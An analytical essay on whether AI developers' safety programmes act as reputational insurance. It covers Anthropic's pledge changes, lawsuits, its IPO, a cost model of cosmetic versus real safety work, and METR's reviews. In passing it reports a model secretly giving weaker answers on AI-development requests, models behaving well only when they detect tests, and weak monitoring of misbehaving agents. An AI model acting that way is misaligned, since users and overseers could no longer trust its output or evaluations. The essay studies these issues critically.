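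A better measure of safety might start with the eight voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes them as covering product safety, security and public trust. A researcher could score how well each company kept them and then see what happened after its next incident. But 15 companies is a small sample, and only the listed ones have share prices. OpenAI, which isn't listed, has more recorded incidents than any listed company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

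### Anthropic's weaker pledge

Anthropic had long published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. According to Help Net Security's *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?*, the company used to promise to keep the risk from its models below set levels regardless of what its competitors did. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that promise with one that depends on what competitors do. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses alone, it only lets a careless one take the lead.

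Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. The opinion piece in Help Net Security criticized the company for softening the commitments that outsiders could check, but concluded that Anthropic still deserved trust for now.

The change had no obvious financial cost. Within three days, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and the Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later backed Anthropic's lawsuit over the label, and the public also supported the company, according to Help Net Security.

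Anthropic's stand may have earned it forgiveness for weakening its pledge. Johnson and Ahn found that people give more credit for a good act when it follows a bad one, and Anthropic took its stand after weakening the pledge. Khlaaf saw hypocrisy instead, reading the pledge as marketing all along. But inattention could explain the mild reaction just as well. Few customers read a developer's safety policy, and there was a bigger story about Anthropic that week.

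### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety features and tests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that one paragraph of the card disclosed an unusual safeguard. The model would deliberately give weaker answers when users asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, and would not tell them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

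Criticism began within hours, some of it from safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the case that developers use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. The next day Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible, but it kept them in place. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, with a notice each time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

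Ball's comment fits the hypocrisy reading best, because Ball treats one bad decision as evidence about Anthropic's whole case for safety, and about other developers' too. Some critics were disappointed admirers, but others had objected for years to Anthropic's refusal to release its models openly and would probably have attacked the policy whatever the company's reputation.

Anthropic's reputation may have earned it leniency, with people accepting its quick apology because they believed it had made an honest mistake. But the company also ended the secrecy they most objected to, so it is hard to say how much its reputation helped. Uzunogullari's experiments suggest that a denial would have hurt the company more. Earlier that year, developers had made a similar complaint, accusing Anthropic of quietly making changes that worsened its coding tool.

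Customers may also stay with a developer because it has the best model, whether or not they have forgiven it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, ignored the dispute and wrote that the model outperformed almost every other public model he had used. Rhee and Haunschild similarly found that carmakers lost less after a recall when they had few equally reputable rivals.

Critics learned about the limits from Anthropic's own document. A developer that imposed the same limits without disclosing them might have avoided the criticism, at least until someone noticed that the answers were weaker.

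### A resignation, a share offering and a delay

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that his resignation made headlines around the world. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

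These people had expected the most of Anthropic, so their anger fits expectancy violation. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's models had become much more powerful, and people who fear powerful AI will worry most about whoever is building it fastest. These researchers might have said the same of a leading developer that had never mentioned safety.

Investors had heard all this and still bought the shares. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of them in the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, compared with the $965 billion that Quiroz-Gutierrez gives for June. Investors may have trusted Anthropic because of its safety record, or they may have cared only about its growth. If the resignation makes it harder to hire safety researchers,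 the harm will come later and may never affect the share price.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and found that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if this cost it money.

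Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic postponed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, or about $70 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

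The market's reaction to the delay doesn't establish that investors reward caution. They may have read the delay as a sign that Anthropic's next model was extraordinarily powerful, because there had been rumors all weekend that the company had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumors, and some experts doubted them. The shares were also volatile. According to two reports in Fortune, they fell below the offer price within a week of the listing and stood about 45% above it by December 4. Chief executive Dario Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would mean that investors had no incident to forgive.

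### OpenAI and Character.AI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they mainly allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

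The suits focus on the gap between what OpenAI said and what its product allegedly did, which supports the hypocrisy reading. But the alleged harms are grave enough that states might have sued even if OpenAI had never called ChatGPT safe. ChatGPT also has so many users that even a rare failure will harm many people. Leniency would be harder to see, because it would consist of suits that officials decided not to bring or settled for less. OpenAI is privately owned, so it has no daily share price to check.

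Character.AI, an AI companion company that investors once valued at more than $1 billion, did much worse. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and on October 12, 2026, it announced bankruptcy, as Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of the earlier valuation. The sale still needed a court's approval.

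OpenAI's survival of similar accusations could be evidence that its safety teams and published policies worked as reputational insurance, but OpenAI also had far more money for lawyers and many other customers to rely on. Character.AI depended on the kind of conversation that the lawsuits were about. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy. A fair comparison would need two companies of similar size and the number of lawsuits relative to the number of people harmed.

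### Audiences that disagree

Anthropic's critics among researchers and staff had the time and knowledge to read long technical documents. They punished the company with resignations, protests and public statements, none of which immediately cost it much money. The investors who could have done so seemed less concerned.

One reason may be that investors can spread their risk across many companies. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) argues that harm confined to one company therefore shouldn't lead them to demand higher returns. Of the four kinds of AI risk news Shen tested, only the misinformation category was reliably linked to returns. Even so, shareholders of the company involved still lose money if its share price falls.

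Officials disagree about what restrictions AI developers should adopt. In June Secretary of War Pete Hegseth refused to lift the supply-chain label Anthropic had received because of its restrictions, while the state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of having too few protections. A developer can't earn credit with both sides simply by adding restrictions, but it might by choosing which ones to add.

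Customers are the least understood group. Barrage and colleagues used gas prices and fuel sales to measure how drivers reacted to BP's oil spill, but nobody has published a similar study for chatbots. A boycott can also be hard to detect when a developer is growing quickly. If 5% of its customers left in protest in a year when its business would otherwise have grown by 60%, it would still grow by 52%.

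For some harms, a developer needs no goodwill to avoid punishment, because nobody has the power to impose it. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that a victim of discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, sue or stop using a service, whereas disinformation harms the public at large and rarely gives any one person a claim.

### When safety statements become evidence

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12, 2026, to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

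The state suits against OpenAI rely on the company's reassurances. If a company says its product is safe for children and it isn't, a court may find that the company deceived its customers. The nonprofits instead use companies' own warnings, which suggest that the companies knew about a danger and carried on. Courts consider such knowledge when deciding whether someone acted recklessly. For example, Mills reports a September post in which Anthropic's alignment lead said AI was developing too fast for the company to keep it safe. If an Anthropic model later caused a disaster, a plaintiff's lawyer could read that post to the jury.

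The argument has limits, because a warning that AI could end humanity doesn't show that a developer knew its chatbot would give a particular teenager dangerous advice. A company could also cite its warnings in its defense, as proof that it was honest about the risks. The nonprofits sued Anthropic despite its reputation, but they meant to halt the whole industry, so they had to name the leading developers whatever their records.

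A listed developer can't simply keep quiet after an incident, because American securities law requires it to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. It can also be liable for half-truths. Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million over how it had described the risk that others would misuse its users' data.

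Companies disclose little about individual incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) traced 307 incidents at 21 listed companies and found that only 1.3% led to a disclosure about the specific incident. Anthropic took on duties to disclose information to investors when it went public, while OpenAI, as a private company, can choose most of what it tells them. Laws that reduce penalties for companies that take precautions give both Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to keep talking about safety, since a company has to describe a precaution to get credit for it.

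## Cosmetic and substantive safety work under the insurance motive

A company that wants leniency after an incident can pay for safety work that prevents harm, or for cheaper work that only appears to. The cheaper work is better value for the company unless someone is fairly likely to expose it. Studies mostly find that companies under pressure add visible good works before they change how they operate. AI developers face the same choice, but outsiders find it harder to tell the two kinds of work apart, and sometimes the developers can't either.

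### The choice in numbers

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of an incident each year, and an incident costs it $100 million. If it does nothing, it expects to lose $10 million a year. If people believe it has a sincere safety program, they punish it less, and an incident costs $60 million.

A real program costs $6 million a year and lowers the chance of an incident to 6%. The company then expects to pay 6 + 0.06 × 60 = $9.6 million a year. A cosmetic program costs only $1 million but leaves the chance at 10%. After an incident, investigators or journalists expose it with probability *q*, and public anger then raises the cost to $140 million. The expected total, in millions of dollars, is

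1 + 0.1 × [60(1 − q) + 140q] = 7 + 8q

| Program | Yearly cost of the program | Chance of an incident | Average cost of an incident | Expected total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100 million | $10.0 million |
| Real | $6 million | 6% | $60 million | $9.6 million |
| Cosmetic, never exposed | $1 million | 10% | $60 million | $7.0 million |
| Cosmetic, exposed a quarter of the time | $1 million | 10% | $80 million | $9.0 million |
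| Cosmetic, exposed half the time | $1 million | 10% | $100 million | $11.0 million |

The cosmetic program is the cheapest choice when *q* is below 32.5%. A hundred companies that choose it will have ten incidents a year between them instead of six. The four extra incidents also hurt customers and bystanders, whose losses don't appear in the table.

This differs from Minor's model, in which charity makes managers less careful. Here the company is as careful as before, and the hope of leniency affects only which program it buys.

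The result depends heavily on the hypocrisy penalty. If exposure only cancels the leniency, returning the cost of an incident to $100 million, the cosmetic program is the better choice when *q* is below 65%. If exposure doubles the cost to $200 million, it is the better choice only when *q* is below about 19%. Since the evidence for a hypocrisy penalty is mixed, a company could reasonably expect any of these outcomes.

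A company also can't lose more than it has. If a $100 million incident would already bankrupt it, a $140 million one would cost it no more, and the cosmetic program is again the better choice up to 65%. This matters for the worst AI incidents, which could cost far more than the developer is worth.

### What makes exposure more likely

Exposure depends partly on what the company claimed. One missing logbook entry can disprove a claim that it tested every pump monthly, but almost nothing can disprove a claim that safety was its highest priority. Investigators who can demand documents and employees who are willing to talk also raise *q*, though small incidents rarely involve either.

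Waiting for an incident is a weak check on cosmetic programs. With a 10% chance of an incident each year and a *q* of 25%, a cosmetic program has a 2.5% chance of exposure each year, so it would last 40 years on average. Yearly inspections work much better. Suppose exposure by an inspector costs the company $20 million in lost business, even without an incident. A 13% chance each year that the inspector spots a cosmetic program is then enough to make the real one cheaper, even if nobody would have exposed the cosmetic one after an incident.

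Fire insurers inspect buildings for this reason. They also set deductibles, which leave the owner to pay the first part of any loss, and exclude some losses, such as fires the owner started. Reputational insurance has rough equivalents of both. The company in the example still pays $60 million after an incident, much like a very large deductible. People also seem to exclude fraud and other deliberate wrongdoing, since good records helped much less in those cases.

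Inspection is harder to reproduce in reputational insurance. A fire insurer pays for inspections out of premiums and keeps the savings when fewer buildings burn. A customer who investigated a company's safety program would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every other customer, so hardly any will. That leaves inspection to regulators, journalists and evaluators whom someone else pays.

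### Whether companies buy CSR as insurance

Some companies seem to treat CSR as protection. The SEC, the American securities regulator, once exposed a randomly chosen group of companies to a greater risk of short selling. *Do Firms Use Corporate Social Responsibility To Insure Against Stock Price Risk?* (Julian, Gao and Jia, 2021) found that these companies then increased their CSR more than others. Because the SEC chose them at random, better management or an expected scandal is unlikely to explain the increase, so this is stronger evidence of motive than most CSR studies offer.

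The extra CSR also reduced short selling of the companies' shares. Julian and colleagues attribute this to an insurance-like effect and not simply to the companies having fewer bad events. But the threat in this experiment came from traders, and a company that fears for its share price has less reason to fix its factories than one that fears an explosion. Companies might choose differently under another kind of threat.

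Other companies take up good works after behaving irresponsibly, which Kang, Germann and Grewal (2016) call penance. Their paper, *Washing Away Your Sins?*, found that penance was common but did little to offset the financial damage.

A competitor's disaster can have a similar effect. HOSS Academic Insights' *Demand-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility* (2026) summarizes a study by García Lara and colleagues of companies in industries where another company had caused a major industrial disaster between 2000 and 2013. The researchers classed better environmental performance overall, or fewer environmental concerns, as substantive, and gains in other areas, or in environmental strengths alone, as symbolic. This use of KLD's ratings is sensible because the concern ratings predicted pollution and the strength ratings didn't.

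Most of the improvement was symbolic, in areas such as diversity and human rights. Some of this work may have helped employees or others, but it would not have prevented a chemical leak. Unlike symbolic work, substantive work raised companies' capital spending and running costs and reduced their margins.

Investors who favored responsible companies kept their shares in those that responded only symbolically. Companies that did either kind of safety work later had better credit ratings than companies that did none, and those that did substantive work had the best ratings. Lenders may eventually have told the two kinds apart, or substantive work may have made those companies safer borrowers. Companies were more likely to do substantive work if they had better governance, if investors or officials watched them closely, or if the disaster was severe and visible. This fits the model because closer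 watching should raise *q*, although well-governed companies might have done the work anyway.

### Repairing a reputation after a data breach

Companies that lose customers' or employees' data respond in several ways at once. *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) compared these companies with unaffected ones and repeated the analysis for 2,700 other events that damaged a company's reputation.

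| Response | After a data breach | After other damaging events |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable donations | $0.7–1.49 million more a year | $0.98–1.85 million more a year |
| Wages per employee | $600–1,200 more a year | No increase |
| Investment in IT security | Increase | No increase |
| Advertising | No increase | No increase |

Political donations and CSR scores also rose after both kinds of event. The donations do nothing to prevent another breach, but companies increased wages by much more. For a company with 10,000 employees, the rise in wages would come to between $6 million and $12 million a year, several times the increase in donations. Wages rose only when the breach had exposed employees' own records, and political donations rose most at companies with large government contracts. Companies seem to spend on whichever audience they most need to win back.

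The evidence on security is less clear than the rest. Companies were 12 percentage points more likely to discuss IT security in their annual reports after a breach, but a company can write about security without improving it.

### Whether companies that report more behave better

*Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior* (Reitmaier, Schultze and Vollmer, 2024) found that companies with more past misbehavior were more likely to publish a CSR report, and that those that published one had more and worse misbehavior afterward. The study covered the world's 500 largest companies between 2003 and 2013 and used critical media coverage to measure misbehavior such as human rights abuses and environmental damage. If publishing a CSR report committed a company to behaving well, the companies that published one should have had less misbehavior.

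An earlier study by Christensen (2016) found that companies faced fewer lawsuits over social responsibility after publishing a report on it. Reitmaier and colleagues point out that both results could be true if reports improve a company's image without changing its conduct, because people would then sue less. A cosmetic program would then still work as reputational insurance. But a company that advertises its responsibility gives reporters a reason to check, so some of the apparent increase in misbehavior may only reflect more media coverage.

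Reitmaier and colleagues also studied clothing companies after the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people. Companies that signed an accord on working conditions misbehaved more, both before and after signing, than companies that didn't sign. Reitmaier and colleagues read this as greenwashing, which seems too harsh. The accord was legally binding and included independent factory inspections. A company could have signed because it was in trouble, kept misbehaving elsewhere, and still made its Bangladeshi suppliers' buildings safer.

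Even a modest sign of commitment may be enough to impress investors. Abe, Diamond and Ito (2017), in *CSR As Insurance*, studied 128 recalls by Japanese carmakers. Share prices held up more than 2 percentage points better at companies with a department that handled CSR alongside other work than at companies with no such department. A department devoted solely to CSR brought no further benefit. However, only two carmakers, Isuzu and Daihatsu, went from having no department to having one, so the estimates that compare each company with itself over time depend heavily on them. Share prices also held up about 2 points better at companies with an executive who spent most of their time on CSR, so investors may have paid some attention to how deep the commitment was.

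### Safety work at AI developers

Some of the many kinds of safety work AI developers can do are both visible and substantive. Nobody has measured how much most of these activities reduce harm, so the last column of the table describes how each one could reduce it.

| Activity | Visible to outsiders? | Cost to the developer | How it could reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Yes | Low to write, possibly high to follow | By changing a decision, such as when to release a model |
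| Ethics board or team | Its existence is, but its influence rarely is | Low to moderate | By stopping or changing a product |
| Safety benchmark | Yes, as a score | Low | By revealing a danger that the developer then fixes |
| System card | Yes | Moderate | By warning users and letting critics find mistakes |
| External testing | Partly | Moderate to high, including the risk of bad findings | By finding what the developer missed or played down |
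| Withheld release | Only if announced | High, in lost sales | By keeping a dangerous model from the public |
| Monitoring and security inside the company | Hardly | High | By catching a misbehaving model or a thief |

AI safety policies have become common. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 for managing the risks of advanced AI, and describe most such efforts as voluntary. A policy is substantive if it makes a developer do something it would otherwise have skipped. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a policy does this, because they don't know what the developer would have done without it.

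An ethics team also costs real money, and its members may be sincere, but it prevents little harm if nobody has to listen to it. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) describes interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics, many of them in technology companies. They often lacked support from senior managers and had to persuade product teams whose targets rewarded launches. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships they relied on. These interviews are several years old and concerned fairness and ethics more than catastrophic risk.

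Withholding a release is harder to fake, because the developer gives up sales. But it protects people only from what the public might do with the model. The company's staff can still use it, including to build the next one. Slowing training is also costly, but it is harder for outsiders to confirm than a withheld release. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

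### When disclosure changes conduct

Making a company's performance public can itself make people safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study finding that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a study in which AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those gaps. In both cases, outsiders saw a figure that the company could improve only by performing better or falsifying its records.

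General warnings have less effect. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to list these risks whether or not they were especially exposed. Their warnings then became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

The same may be happening with AI. Companies' filings omitted the relevant type of risk for 26% of AI incidents in the first half of 2026, down from 68% in 2022. But when a company had already listed the risk, it left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and reworded it without adding anything about that risk after another 44%. Some companies did act after an incident. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to regulators, courts and the press, not to the filings.

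The improvement barely extended to harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies are rarely punished for these harms, so the insurance motive is unlikely to produce even cosmetic work on them.

### Benchmarks that track capability

A model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, can rise without any safety work, so it often isn't the kind of number that mine operators had to publish. Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large number of language models in *Safetywashing*. They combined ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it.

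Scores on some popular safety benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, closely followed models' general capability. Scores on others didn't, and more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, where knowing more lowers the score. A developer that reported only the benchmarks that follow capability could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

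Suppose a new model scores 75 on a truthfulness test and its predecessor scored 60. If other models with the same gain in capability improved by 13 points, only 2 of the 15 points could reflect special effort. The other 13 are still worth having, since a more truthful model misleads fewer people. But they would have come without special effort, so they are not evidence that the developer was especially careful.

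Such a claim is also hard to expose because the score is accurate and the developer may sincerely believe it reflects safety work. In the model above, *q* would be close to zero even if investigators read all of the developer's documents.

Bengio and colleagues report that models can now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model could behave well only when it detects a test. Cotra says it is also hard to know whether a developer's training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks. She argues that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. If so, more auditors won't help much until companies make such claims.

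### Customers who pay for safety

A developer may have a reason to invest in safety even if it expects no leniency. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money and reputation, while in the basic model the developer loses nothing directly. But agencies will pay more for a safer AI, so the developer profits from making it safer.

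In the model, the developer first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and each agency decides how much training to add. The cost of accidents falls in proportion to 1/*n*^β, where *n* is the amount of training data. If β is ½, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the cost of its accidents.

Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from winning those customers, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch.

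The developer may invest too little because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost it $3 million and save each of five agencies $1 million, for a combined net gain of $2 million. If the developer can bargain for only half of the savings, it gets $2.5 million and doesn't do the training. The agencies would cover the shortfall if they negotiated together, but each negotiates alone.

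This picture is more encouraging than the choice between real and cosmetic programs, partly because the model leaves out cosmetic work, so every dollar of safety investment lowers the chance of an accident. In practice, a travel agency may have to judge a chatbot's safety from the developer's own benchmarks. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, and the main welfare measure omits the harm accidents do to consumers. The model therefore suggests that the market will pay for fewer embarrassing answers, but it can't show that the market will pay to prevent a disaster whose victims are mostly not customers.

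In the model, minimum safety standards raise investment, although very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market. This assumes that the regulator enforces the standard perfectly, and so can always tell how safe the developer's model is.

### Outside checks on Anthropic

The most detailed published attempts to check a developer's safety claims come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR has reviewed several of the published risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response.

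On October 20, METR published a review of the next report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

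METR had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as security, but an outsider who read only the public version would still have overrated a safeguard that is important and hard to see.

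However, the public version did cover several awkward episodes, which the blogger thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company interested only in its image would probably have left that out.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's report, and the company could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That reflects well on Anthropic, but a reader can't tell how often a veto leads an evaluator to soften its criticism in advance.

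Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's, much more than METR had before. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment the previous month. The update also listed conditions for a good evaluator, such as holding no shares in the developer.

The first results appeared on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might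 already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the first assessment, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe roughly what they covered. Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full version. In a letter to the committee, White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

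These reviews raise the chance that someone will notice weak safety work before an incident, which is when checking seems most useful based on the numbers. They don't ensure that anyone will punish it. The company also decides which evaluators to let in and what they may publish. Even evaluators that own no shares have some reason to be polite if they expect to need access again, although METR's published criticism shows little sign of this so far.

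### Whether reputation pays for real safety work

Defenders of the insurance motive can argue that it pays for safety work a company would otherwise skip, and the figures at the start of this section support them. Without leniency, the real program would cost 6 + 0.06 × 100 = $12 million a year, including expected losses, and the company would do better to spend nothing and expect to lose $10 million. Leniency lowers the program's total to $9.6 million, which makes it worth buying. A hundred companies that bought it would average six incidents a year between them instead of ten.

 

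Whether the insurance motive makes real safety work worth its cost depends on how well people can tell real programs from cosmetic ones. If people forgive only companies whose programs are real, a real program saves $6.4 million a year in expected incident costs, more than the $6 million the company spends on it. If they forgive any company that appears to have a program, replacing a cosmetic program with a real one saves only $2.4 million and costs an extra $5 million.

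A reputation for safety can also raise money directly, by attracting customers, investors and staff. Employees who want more safety work may be able to hold their managers to public promises. Anthropic's decision to give METR access fits this account because it followed a public commitment within weeks, although the company might have done it anyway.

A developer can spend the money its reputation brings in on anything, including more powerful models. If a good reputation brings in $100 million and $90 million goes to making models more capable, the remaining $10 million of safety work may not offset the added risk. That depends on how dangerous the new models are and whether a less careful competitor would have built them anyway, and nobody has good figures for either.

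The defense is weakest for work that outsiders can't see. Suppose a developer spends its $6 million on monitoring its models internally, which lowers the chance of an incident to 6% as before. If outsiders can't confirm that the monitoring exists, they won't be lenient, and the developer will expect to pay $12 million a year. It would save $2 million by doing nothing, and $5 million by publishing a cosmetic program that nobody could expose.
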